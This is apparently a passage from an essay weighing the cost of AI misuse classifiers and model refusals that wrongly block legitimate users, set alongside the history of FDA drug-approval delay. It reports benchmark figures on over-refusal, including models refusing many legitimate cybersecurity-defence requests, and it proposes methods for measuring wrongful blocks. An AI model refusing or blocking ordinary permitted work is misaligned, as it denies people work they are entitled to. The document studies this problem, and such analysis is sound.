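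The results for Kimi K2.6 are harder to explain, because Marshall and colleagues found that it also refused fewer than 30% of the prompts it should have refused. The two teams may have accessed the model through different hosting companies, which can add their own filters.

Models' behaviour also changes without a new version number. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July, weeks after the first run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the prompts it should refuse, up from 45.5%, while GPT-5.5's figure fell by 15 percentage points. Their scores on the harmless questions barely changed. Test results may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves a few months later.

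Campbell and colleagues used real requests instead of writing their own. They collected 2,390 from a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request for help had a legitimate purpose. The requests went to three models from 2024, which refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

Here, too, refusal rates varied widely by type of request. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (making it more difficult to attack) and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading log files. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

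The models refused 21.8% of requests when students said they were authorised or on the defending team, against 11.6% without such a statement. Those students may have been asking about more sensitive tasks, but when the researchers removed the statements from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests that include the claim. Users who discover this will say less about what they are doing, which leaves the company with less evidence that they are legitimate.

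These figures are too old to describe current models. They mostly measure the models' own refusals rather than blocks by classifiers, because the contest requests went to models that predate most of today's classifiers. Campbell and colleagues also found refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they counted vague advice as a refusal. The study's strength is that its requests come from people doing a real job under pressure, in roughly the proportions the job required.

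### Counting blocks in real traffic

A benchmark measures the refusal rate only on questions its designers chose. A company has to study its own traffic to learn how many users it wrongly blocks, and it can do this in several ways.

A company can run a classifier in the background, as Anthropic did to obtain its 0.05% figure. Users still get their answers, so the company can see what they asked for, what they received and what they did next. Anthropic could also run its current biology classifier over the 133 million contractor exchanges, nearly all of which were harmless.

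Somebody still has to decide which flags are mistakes. Because the classifier doesn't block anything during a background test, misuse can get through unless another safeguard is active, and the test can't show how people react to being blocked. It also misses anyone whom an earlier classifier has already driven away.

A company can deal with the problem of judging flags by having experts review a random sample of blocks. This lets it count its mistakes quite accurately, even if it gets only a rough idea of how much misuse it is stopping. Suppose biologists read 400 of the 5,000 blocks in the earlier example and consider two of them harmful. The best estimate is that 4,975 of the 5,000 blocks were wrongful, and the true number is very likely between 4,910 and 4,997. The number of harmful requests the classifier caught could be anywhere from 3 to 90.

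The reviewers see only what the user wrote, so they can't settle cases like the venom atlas. Their sample also leaves out every question that people have stopped asking. It may miss some of the most valuable requests too, because Anthropic keeps no data from some businesses that use Fable 5.1, and those may include drug companies.

A company could measure how blocks affect users by applying a looser threshold to a randomly chosen group of accounts in a low-risk area such as school biology. It could then compare how many users in each group finish their task, reword the question or come back the following week. Because the groups are assigned at random, any systematic difference between them must come from the threshold. Randomising by account is safer than randomising by request, which would let an attacker resend the same question until it was judged under the looser threshold.

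This is the most convincing method, but it isn't suitable where the stakes are highest. No company should let through a random share of questions about making a virus more contagious. The experiment also needs about 6,500 people in each group to detect reliably that blocks lower the return rate from 80% to 78%, and a service may not have 13,000 users in a specialist field such as toxicology. When a company has already decided to loosen a classifier, it can run the experiment at no extra risk by giving the new version to half of its users a few weeks early.

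A cheaper method is to let users appeal through a button beside each block. A reviewer can then ask who they are and what they were trying to do. Appeals are useful for finding examples of wrongful blocks, but they are a poor way to count them because the company doesn't know what share of wrongly blocked users appeal. It would receive 100 appeals if 2% of the 5,000 wrongly blocked users appealed, or if there were only 1,000 such users and 10% appealed. Some appeals may also come from attackers, and automated pipelines that are wrongly blocked usually can't appeal.

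None of these methods reaches a toxicologist who stopped using the model last year. A survey can, if it isn't sent only to current customers. The company could ask members of a professional society whether they use the model, what they no longer ask it and what they do instead. People with a grievance are more likely to reply, and most can't tell whether a classifier or the model refused them, or how good the missing answer would have been. But even a rough survey would show whether the block rate fell because service improved or because toxicologists left. A company that can afford only two of these methods would do well to combine a survey with expert review, since each covers people the other misses.

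When a classifier diverts requests to a weaker model, the company can also measure how much worse the answers are by putting a sample of the diverted questions to both models and having experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the fallback 85%, then 5,000 diversions produce about 250 fewer correct answers. For the giraffe question, the loss might be close to zero. This comparison doesn't measure the interruption to the user, and it doesn't apply to software without a fallback, where a blocked user gets no answer.

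### What did the user lose?

The cost rule needs both the number of wrongful blocks and the average harm from each one, but there is very little evidence about the harm. Marshall and colleagues list the actual harm to scientists among the questions they still hope to study. The benchmarks record only whether a model answered, so they give a refused exam question the same weight as a refusal that costs a scientist a month of research.

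Individual cases help only a little. Patro lost the time he had spent on his instructions, plus whatever Fable 5 would have done better than another tool. He eventually got his program rewritten, and the new version is gaining features quickly. His loss was real but probably modest, and we can't judge its size by how annoyed he was.

A test that Anthropic designed to study danger provides some evidence of larger losses. Anthropic paired six biologists with AI specialists and gave each team 16 hours to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus using Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra safeguards. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic treats this as a warning, because a model that can replace scarce experts could help someone develop a new weapon. But the participants were protecting a crop, so the result also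 suggests how much a plant scientist might lose when a classifier sends her questions to the fallback model. No team used the fallback model, so the test can't measure that loss.

The average cost of a wrongful block may depend almost entirely on a few requests. Anthropic mentions captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom. A question from a project like that could look the same as hundreds of idle questions about snakes. Suppose 4,999 of the 5,000 wrongful blocks cost the user $2 each, and the other delays a medicine and costs $1 million. The average is then about $202, a hundred times the typical loss. If a missed misuse costs $100,000, as before, using the average instead of the typical loss raises the break-even chance of misuse from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 500.

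A reviewer who reads 400 of those blocks has a 92% chance of missing the one that did the most harm, and might not recognise it even if they read it. Random sampling is therefore a good way to count wrongful blocks but a bad way to estimate how much harm they do. To find the most harmful ones, a company would have to start with laboratories and hospitals, ask which projects a block had delayed, and follow those projects for years.

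## What did slow drug approval cost?

Patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug are hard to identify, as are toxicologists who have stopped asking questions. Researchers have estimated the loss by comparing countries, by comparing the years before and after a change in the law, and by multiplying the lives a drug saves each month by the months of delay. Some of the estimates are solid, but others come from campaigners, and a few of those have become exaggerated through repetition.

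### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in Germany in 1957 and eventually reached more than 40 countries. In 1960 a company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held it back while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1961, with the application still pending, news broke that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimates that there would have been 10,000 to 19,000 more victims if the FDA had approved it.

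Kelsey's caution prevented a disaster, but luck helped. She was worried about nerve damage, and further laboratory work might not have revealed the greater danger of birth defects, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments found none. A 2024 article in *Regulation*, the free-market Cato Institute's magazine, argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide eventually if the news from Europe hadn't arrived first.

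Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which passed both houses unanimously, according to *New Rules for New Drugs*, an article in the Milbank Quarterly. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after submitting its safety data unless the FDA objected. Now the company had to wait for FDA approval and prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA also gained control over tests on people. *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) points out that the new requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide, which the old law had already kept off the American market.

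A drug regulator can make two mistakes: approving a bad drug, and rejecting or delaying a good one. Researchers often call these Type I and Type II errors, but those labels are confusing when drug approval is compared with misuse classification. A drug trial looks for benefit, so its false positive (Type I error) is a bad drug that gets through, whereas a misuse classifier looks for harm, so its false positive is a good request that gets stopped. Authors also disagree about what makes a drug bad. A Type I error means approving an ineffective drug in one of the studies below, and a harmful one in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page from a website critical of the FDA. The terms "wrongful approval" and "wrongful delay" are less ambiguous.

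### Britain as a comparison

The pharmacologist William Wardell looked for wrongful delay by comparing the United States with Britain, which had similar medical standards but didn't require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) covered the decade from 1962. Nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first as came to the United States first.

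The timing suggests that the law contributed to the delay. *Deadly Overcaution* (Kazman, 1990), written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, cites figures for drugs that reached both the United States and Britain. Those introduced between 1962 and 1965 reached the United States six months earlier on average. Those introduced from 1966 to 1971, once the law had taken full effect, reached Britain 15 months earlier.

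The best-established finding in this field is that the United States got many drugs later than Britain for about two decades. The gap had begun to narrow by 1974, when Britain's lead in antibacterial drugs disappeared. But *The drug lag* (Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues, 1989) found an average lag of 1.9 years both for 1978 to 1982 and for 1983 to 1987. Britain's lead was longest in respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years, and shortest in drugs against infection, at 0.8 years.

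This doesn't show that American patients were worse off. A count of drugs gives the fifth similar painkiller the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease, and the delay includes time before a company applied for approval. The country that approves a drug first also takes more of the risk. Wardell and Lasagna therefore searched for toxic drugs that Britain had sold and later withdrawn or restricted, and that the United States had never had. They found three, none of which had done much damage, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained.

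A longer list of drugs makes the result less lopsided. In the 1960s, concentrated asthma inhalers containing the drug isoproterenol killed about 3,500 children in Britain and other countries. The United States never had that version, but the FDA can't take much credit because no one had submitted it for approval. Practolol, a heart drug, injured about 1,000 British patients, and doctors recognised its side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use. No trial before approval would have been large enough to find them. Waiting for another country to try a drug first does protect people from such surprises, but only if some other country is willing to do so.

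### Peltzman's missing drugs

Wardell's method can't detect a drug that no company ever developed. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to estimate how many such drugs there were. In a 1973 study, he fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962, relating the number of new drugs to measures of earlier demand, such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used the model to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the new law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page written by critics of the agency, gives his estimate as 41 a year, compared with the actual figure of 16.

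Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He estimated that the missing drugs cost consumers $350–450 million a year, while the benefit of keeping out ineffective ones was about $100 million. He compared the net cost to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at his university.

The forecast is the weak point because Peltzman's model contains only demand, so it counts anything else that changed around 1962 as an effect of the law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists several other possible causes of the decline. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. After thalidomide, companies had their own reasons to be careful, and doctors may have become slower to prescribe new drugs. Better toxicity tests also made development more expensive, and companies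 might have adopted them even without the law. Gieringer adds that the decline began some months before the law took effect and that it also occurred in other countries.

Peltzman's conclusion can hold even if the forecast is far off, provided that his prices are right. If the cost is proportional to the number of missing drugs and the law caused half of the shortfall, the cost is $175–225 million, still well above the $100 million benefit. If the law caused a quarter of the shortfall, the cost and benefit are about equal.

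Later work tried to separate the causes. The economist Martin Baily related new drugs to research spending and included a measure of how far earlier discoveries had used up the opportunities for new ones. Both regulation and this depletion seemed to matter, and his equation implies that the law more than tripled the research spending needed for each new drug. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of regulation remained, but that of depletion was no longer statistically significant. They proposed using Britain as a control, since thalidomide and a shortage of new ideas should have affected both countries.

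Even that control is imperfect. American companies sold many of their drugs in Britain, so an American law could reduce the number of new drugs there too. Comparing the two countries would then understate the law's effect. The economist Steven Wiggins used only data from the 1970s and estimated that regulation had cut the rate of new drugs by 60%. Economists who studied the question generally agreed that the law reduced innovation but disagreed on how much. Peltzman's figure of 25 missing drugs a year is best read as an upper estimate.

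### Were the missing drugs any good?

The FDA first replied that few valuable drugs had been lost. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, so the law had mainly kept out useless ones, which would make the decline in new drugs a success.

Peltzman had checked this against the opinions of hospitals, expert panels advising state welfare agencies, and a council of the American Medical Association. Their ratings suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues also looked at sales. They found that drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of the prescription market at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for drugs introduced between 1967 and 1971. If only worthless drugs had disappeared, and doctors had seldom prescribed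 them, the share should have fallen much less.

But sales are a poor measure of health. Gieringer observes that worthless and even harmful patent medicines had often made fortunes. Doctors before 1962 also had less evidence about whether a drug worked, which was one reason for requiring that evidence. Wardell and Lasagna, who thought the FDA much too slow, still credited the law with ending the use of untested new medicines. Requiring evidence improves decisions about every drug that reaches the market, and Peltzman's market figures may not capture that benefit.

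### From delay to deaths

Gieringer wanted an estimate in lives instead of dollars. He looked at how far American death rates fell between 1950 and 1977 for diseases in which drugs had made a difference, chiefly high blood pressure and stroke, and asked medical experts how much of each decline was due to drugs. The total was 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people.

Over 27 years, that is an improvement of about 19 to 38 per 100,000 per decade. If every drug had arrived a year later, the country would have spent the decade one year behind on that improvement. In a population of around 200 million, this means roughly 37,000 to 76,000 extra deaths per decade, which is Gieringer's figure. He then adjusted it for the FDA's actual review times for important drugs, reported to average 8 to 19 months, and excluded tuberculosis from the lower estimate, which gave 21,000 to 120,000 deaths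 per decade.

He compared this with the harm from drug disasters that the United States had escaped. Judging by other developed countries, he thought stricter regulation had prevented about 5,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade, or 10,000 at most. On these figures, delay killed at least twice as many people as stricter regulation protected, and possibly 24 times as many.

Gieringer calls his estimates rough and gives several reasons why they might be too high. For example, doctors made little use of drugs for high blood pressure until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first ones appeared, so earlier approval might have saved few lives. The estimates might also be too low, because they leave out non-fatal illness and drugs that never reached the market.

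A more serious problem is that drugs the FDA had approved before 1962, when delays were short, saved most of the lives in his table. The calculation therefore estimates how many deaths a delay would cause if new drugs kept improving at the old pace, not how many people died because of an actual delay. He also measures the benefit of regulation against other countries, which had their own regulators, but the harm of delay against immediate approval. This difference may not matter much in practice, since a government audit found that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster. The estimate is good enough to show that delay could plausibly cause tens of thousands of deaths in a decade, but it can't support a particular number.

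### Beta blockers, step by step

Beta blockers, which slow the heart, are the usual example of a deadly delay. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain did, and only for relatively minor uses. It approved propranolol for angina, a kind of chest pain, about five years later. In November 1981 it approved another beta blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year.

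The basic calculation is

deaths from delay = years of delay × lives the drug saves per year.

The trial behind the approval had appeared seven months earlier. At 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, a seven-month delay means about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But Wardell had pointed to evidence from as early as 1974 that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks. If the delay began then, it lasted seven years and led to about 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. Gieringer gives both estimates, which differ by a factor of 12 only because they use different starting dates.

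The annual figure also depends on the assumptions that the FDA estimated the benefit correctly and that patients who could benefit would have received the drug. Doctors usually take years to adopt a new treatment, but if approval comes a year later, the whole rise in use comes a year later, so the loss is still one year of benefits at the level that use finally reaches. If only half of the suitable patients ever took the drug, the loss would be half as large.

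The calculation also assumes that nobody benefited during the delay. Propranolol was already on the American market, and doctors could legally prescribe it after a heart attack, although most were reluctant to use a drug for a purpose the FDA hadn't approved. Suppose beta blockers would save 8,000 lives a year if every suitable patient took one, half of those patients would eventually have done so, and a quarter of that half were already getting one. A seven-year delay would then have led to 8,000 × 7 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 21,000 deaths, and a seven-month delay to 1,750.

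Campaigners have generally cited larger numbers. In *Drug Lag*, Henninger says that beta blockers save at least 10,000 lives a year and were unavailable in the United States until 1976, nine years after they became available in Europe. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* attributes an estimate of 119,000 total deaths to Louis Lasagna, Wardell's co-author, but doesn't show how he reached it.

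| Source | Delay | Lives per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gieringer, from the decisive trial | 7 months | 6,500–10,000 | 4,000–5,800 |
| Gieringer, from the first evidence | 7 years | 6,500–10,000 | 45,000–70,000 |
| Henninger | 9 years | at least 10,000 | at least 90,000 (implied) |
| Lasagna, according to the Cato Institute | 7 years | 17,000 (implied) | 119,000 |

Henninger's dates can't be right for all beta blockers, because one of them, propranolol, was on sale from 1968. Lasagna's total requires an annual benefit well above the top of the FDA's range.

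The FDA delayed approving beta blockers because it suspected that several of them caused tumours. It required long-term animal studies, since patients would take the drugs for years. Wardell replied that practolol alone could be saving 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol is an awkward example because it injured British patients. But the United States had about four times Britain's population, so a similar disaster might have injured 4,000 Americans, fewer than half the number Wardell thought the drug could save each year. On these figures, the delay did more harm than it prevented, if the early evidence was strong enough to act on.

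That condition is hard to judge fairly afterwards. We now know that beta blockers worked, but a regulator in 1974 would have had other promising drugs to consider, some of which later failed. Imagine ten drugs with equally good early results. Two would each save 5,000 lives a year, while the other eight have no benefit and would each kill 500 people a year through side effects. Releasing all ten early saves 10,000 people a year and kills 4,000, a net gain of 6,000. Someone who studies only the two successes will report that waiting lost 10,000 lives a year. Delay does harm in both calculations, but choosing the examples in hindsight exaggerates how much.

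Kazman's examples include a drug of uncertain merit. He criticises the FDA's advisers for holding back TPA, a heart attack treatment that seemed much more effective than an older drug, streptokinase. An endnote to his article mentions a newer study that found the two worked about equally well.

### Numbers that grow

Death estimates can change as people repeat them, as happened with misoprostol, a drug that prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. The FDA attributed 10,000 to 20,000 deaths a year to these ulcers. Kazman assumed that everyone at risk would take misoprostol and that it would prevent 94% of the deaths. He estimated that 8,000 to 15,000 people died because of the FDA's nine-and-a-half-month review, a figure he called inexact but a fair starting point.

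A post on the economics site Econlib (2017) gives the same 8,000 to 15,000 as a yearly figure. It then counts the delay from 1985, when some other countries already had the drug, and attributes 20,000 to 50,000 deaths to the FDA. This total is higher partly because the post defines delay differently, which is debatable, and partly because it mistakenly treats nine and a half months as a year.

Gieringer's estimate has also grown in retelling. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* says that he put the loss of life in the hundreds of thousands. His published range was 21,000 to 120,000 per decade, so a total that high would take at least two decades near the top of the range. The *Cato Handbook* uses a different method for interleukin-2, a cancer drug, reporting that 25,000 Americans died of kidney cancer during the FDA's three-and-a-half-year review. The passage doesn't say how many of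 them the drug would have saved, so the figure doesn't show how many deaths the delay caused.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

All these estimates measure the losses from a past delay. A regulator would find it more useful to know how much evidence to demand for the next drug. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat answer that question in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), using the kind of cost rule that Elkan describes for classifiers.

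By custom, a trial must be strict enough that a useless drug has only a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the disease is a mild illness or a fatal cancer. An earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the alternative in detail. It assumes that a drug either works or only causes side effects, and that each is equally likely before the trial. In the model, wrongful approval exposes patients to the side effects, which have a severity of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Wrongful rejection leaves them with the disease, whose severity on the same scale is based on American data on deaths and disability.

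Once the trial is over, the regulator should approve the drug if

probability that it works > harm of side effects ÷ (harm of side effects + harm of disease).

Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so a drug for it needs a 9% chance of working. Prostate cancer scores 0.05, mainly because good treatments already exist, so a new drug for it needs a 58% chance.

The model also chooses the size of the trial. A larger trial makes both errors rarer, but it exposes more volunteers to a drug that may be useless, and it delays a drug that works for everyone else. Minimising the total harm gives a different pass mark for each disease. These are from the 2015 version:

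| Disease | Severity | Best chance of a useless drug passing |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The main result held up in the published version, which gives 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. With a pass mark of 27.9%, about 22% of the drugs approved for pancreatic cancer would be useless. That is acceptable in the model because the patients have so little to lose.

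The economist Alex Tabarrok (2015), in *A Deadly Caution*, took the paper as proof that the FDA is far too conservative. That is a fair reading for severe diseases. The best threshold is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 table. But the other five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease, make up about three-quarters of all the cases in the table, so the model supports a stricter threshold for most of the illness it covers. The model most clearly shows that a single threshold for every disease is too strict for some and too lenient for others.

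The exact percentages are less reliable, because they depend heavily on the share of drugs assumed to work. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, instead of half, the best figure would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo. If only 20% worked, the paper's formula gives roughly 14% for a trial of the same size. The FDA may know enough about past drugs to choose between these assumptions.

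The model also counts the harm of rejecting an effective drug as the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug were a cure. Most new cancer drugs do much less. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, rejecting it would do about as much harm as approving a useless one. For a disease of that severity and similar rarity, the table's best figure is 4.5%, still slightly looser than the customary threshold.

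Tabarrok thinks the model errs in the other direction, because it takes the supply of drugs as given when expensive trials discourage companies from developing them. He also argues that wrongful approvals get corrected, because doctors notice the side effects, while a rejected drug rarely gets another chance. The first point agrees with what economists found about the 1962 law. The second is generally true, but correction can be slow. The diarrhoea drug clioquinol crippled or blinded people in Japan for more than a decade before the country banned it in 1970, and the government eventually recognised about 11,000 victims.

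### The lag reverses

New drugs no longer generally reach Britain before the United States. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. About 64% of those approved by both the FDA and the European regulator reached the United States first. The FDA also finished its first review faster, in a median of 303 days against 366 in Europe. According to the FDA's annual reports for 2022 to 2024, roughly two-thirds of its new drugs had not yet been approved anywhere else. The agency became faster after reforms in the 1990s, when drug companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews.

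Figures from the 1970s and 1980s therefore don't show how long American patients wait today compared with Europeans. Wardell's comparison is decades out of date as a description of the FDA.

The reversal doesn't show that caution no longer harms patients. Which country approves a drug first depends partly on where companies apply first, and the United States is their largest market. Comparing approval dates also leaves out the years of trials before an application. Britain was useful to Wardell because it let companies sell drugs without formal proof that the drugs worked. It has required that proof since 1971, so comparing the two countries can no longer show how much longer the requirement makes patients wait. If every regulator demands the same long trial, patients everywhere wait equally long and the measured lag is zero.

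*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) finds that accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy. The case for speed is strongest in a pandemic, when each month of delay does so much harm, and most drugs would show a far smaller gain. The paper also identifies a harm that older studies missed. People waiting for an approved treatment often turn to others that the FDA doesn't control and that may be neither safe nor effective. A regulator that counts only the dangerous drugs it kept off the market will miss the harm from these substitutes.

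## Is one kind of error blamed more than the other?

An official can have reasons to delay a useful drug even when she knows the delay does harm. The victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the victims of a delay, and reporters can find out who approved the drug. An official who wants to protect her career will therefore demand more evidence than patients' interests justify.

Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 500 people. Approving it saves a net 850 lives on average. But suppose the official who decides gains one point of reputation if the drug works and loses 100 if it kills. Approval then lowers her reputation by 9.1 points on average, while delay leaves it unchanged.

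Whoever sets the threshold of a misuse classifier may face the same problem. With the invented figures used earlier, a company should block a request once the chance of misuse passes about 1 in 10,000. If the person setting the threshold expects ten times as much blame for missed misuse as the harm warrants, she will block at 1 in 100,000.

### Accounts from inside the FDA

In the early 1980s, Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed human insulin, the first drug made by gene splicing. In an article for the Hoover Institution, he recalls that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad "if anything goes wrong". Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday and persuaded the supervisor's boss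 to sign. Fear of blame delayed the drug, but a more senior official approved it despite the risk of sharing that blame.

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner from 1973 to 1976, attributed the pressure to Congress. In a passage that Henninger quotes, Schmidt said that hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count, and that staff who settled a controversy by approving a drug could expect an investigation. Critics of the agency often quote another sentence, in which Schmidt said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. Henninger dates the remark to 1972 and other writers date it to 1974, but Schmidt did not take office until July 1973, according to the FDA's *Alexander Schmidt*.

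A Senate hearing in August 1974 supports Schmidt's complaint, but not quite the claim that Congress never looked at delay. According to the transcript, the US Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), Senate staff had told Schmidt that the subject would be drug lag, and he prepared a statement on it. Senator Edward Kennedy opened by saying that some critics thought the FDA too slow and others thought it too lax. But the first day's witnesses included 11 current and former FDA employees, who complained that the agency was too lax. Schmidt put his statement on drug lag aside and spent his appearance answering them.

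He told the senators that both groups of critics were talking about the same drugs. One was propranolol, a beta blocker that features in estimates of deaths from delayed approval. A medical journal had just attacked the FDA for keeping it from patients with high blood pressure. But one of the agency's advisers testified that, contrary to the FDA's claim, her committee had not recommended it for angina. The FDA produced records showing that the committee had voted four to one in favour, with her dissenting. A House committee had already held long hearings that year on the angina approval, so Congress had investigated the FDA for approving a drug that critics now say was fatally delayed.

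The FDA's procedures once added to the imbalance. Richard Crout, who ran its drugs bureau, told the senators that in the 1960s the commissioner had to sign approvals, while a medical officer or division director could sign a rejection. Only approvals, therefore, put the agency's most prominent person at risk. Crout said the agency had since changed this. He also called it stupid to think that senior officials wanted "another thalidomide" on their consciences. He was defending them against the charge of favouring industry, but his remark also confirms how much they feared a wrongful approval.

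That fear was still present in the early 1980s, when Viscusi and Zeckhauser taught a course in decision analysis to FDA officials. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015), they recall asking the officials why they didn't want to rely on estimates of a drug's risk when the evidence was uncertain. The officials most often answered that they didn't want to be responsible for the next thalidomide.

### Pressure to say yes

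The employees who testified in 1974 described the opposite pressure. They said that managers had harassed them when they made decisions against the interests of drug companies, and that they had been excluded from meetings, told to change memoranda and transferred to work outside their specialties. Schmidt said that other interpretations of some of these events were equally valid, and promised to investigate. An oral history published by the FDA also describes reviewers who complained of pressure to approve drugs they considered unproven or even unsafe. If even some of these accounts were accurate, a reviewer could damage her career by rejecting a drug.

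The simple version of the blame argument is incomplete because drug companies can contest delays. Patients may not know that a delayed drug would have helped them, but the company knows which product it can't sell, and it can appeal, go to court or complain to Congress. This pressure partly corrects the bias towards delay, but it works best for profitable drugs, which aren't always the ones patients most need.

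Patients can also make themselves visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs two weeks later. Miller, a critic of the FDA, thinks its officials were still protecting themselves, this time from "a thrashing on the evening news for foot-dragging". He worries that other drugs with greater benefits got less attention because their supporters were less organised.

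People can't always identify the victims of a bad approval either. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) cites an FDA epidemiologist's suggestion that the painkiller Vioxx caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. Many people have heart attacks without taking Vioxx, so a family could rarely be sure that it caused a particular death. The maker withdrew the drug after a trial showed twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes. The blame argument works best when a drug causes a rare and striking injury, as thalidomide did.

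An FDA lawyer told the political scientist David Seidman, "If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today." Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), thought this was surely correct. The FDA later approved thalidomide as a cancer treatment, even though it was known to cause severe birth defects. Officials can accept a notorious risk when the benefit is large and they can see who will receive it.

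Fear of blame can even keep a dangerous drug on sale. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA, like any agency, hesitates to admit a past mistake. Their example is the diabetes drug Avandia, which the FDA left on the market despite considerable evidence linking it to heart attacks. An official who has approved a drug may find it safer to defend the decision than to reverse it.

The FDA is also much more relaxed about risks that doctors take on their own responsibility. In 2001, office-based doctors in the United States recorded about 150 million uses of drugs for purposes the agency hadn't approved, and 73% of those uses had little or no scientific support. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that the FDA mostly ignores such uses. Officials who feared blame for their own decisions more than harm to patients would behave this way, although the FDA also has less authority over doctors than over drug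 companies.

### A sincere preference for the known risk

The argument so far assumes that officials know which decision is best for patients and choose another to protect themselves. But many people sincerely think that killing a patient with a drug is worse than letting one die without it. Psychologists call this preference omission bias when it leads to worse results.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser put the difference into a formula. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by i through its benefits and lowers it by r through its side effects. Someone who cares only about survival should take it whenever i is greater than r. Someone who gives a death caused by the drug w times the weight of a death it could have prevented should take it only when

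i > w × r.

With w at 1.5, a drug with a 10% chance of killing a patient must have more than a 15% chance of saving him. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think w should be 1. Others would defend a higher figure because they believe doctors have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to prevent it.

Zeckhauser and his wife once faced this choice. Her doctors said a bone marrow transplant for her breast cancer had a 4% chance of killing her, and that they didn't like doing such procedures. When the couple asked about the benefit, the doctors reluctantly guessed it would improve her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. The transplant was the right choice even if deaths from treatment count twice as much (w = 2), so the doctors' reluctance suggests they either gave those deaths a very high weight or didn't compare the two numbers.

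Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect that the FDA makes the second mistake, by setting separate limits for harm and benefit. If it rejected every drug that killed more than 1% of patients, it would reject one that killed 2% and saved 20%. But they say outsiders can't readily observe how the agency weighs harm against benefit. They criticise a simplified picture of the FDA and don't measure how biased it is.

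Their best experimental evidence comes from 91 state judges. Viscusi asked the judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two versions of a drug used in CAT scans. The old one killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but scientists' estimates ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was probably safer, 57% of the judges chose the old one. Over a million patients, the old drug would cause ten deaths and the new one an expected 6.7.

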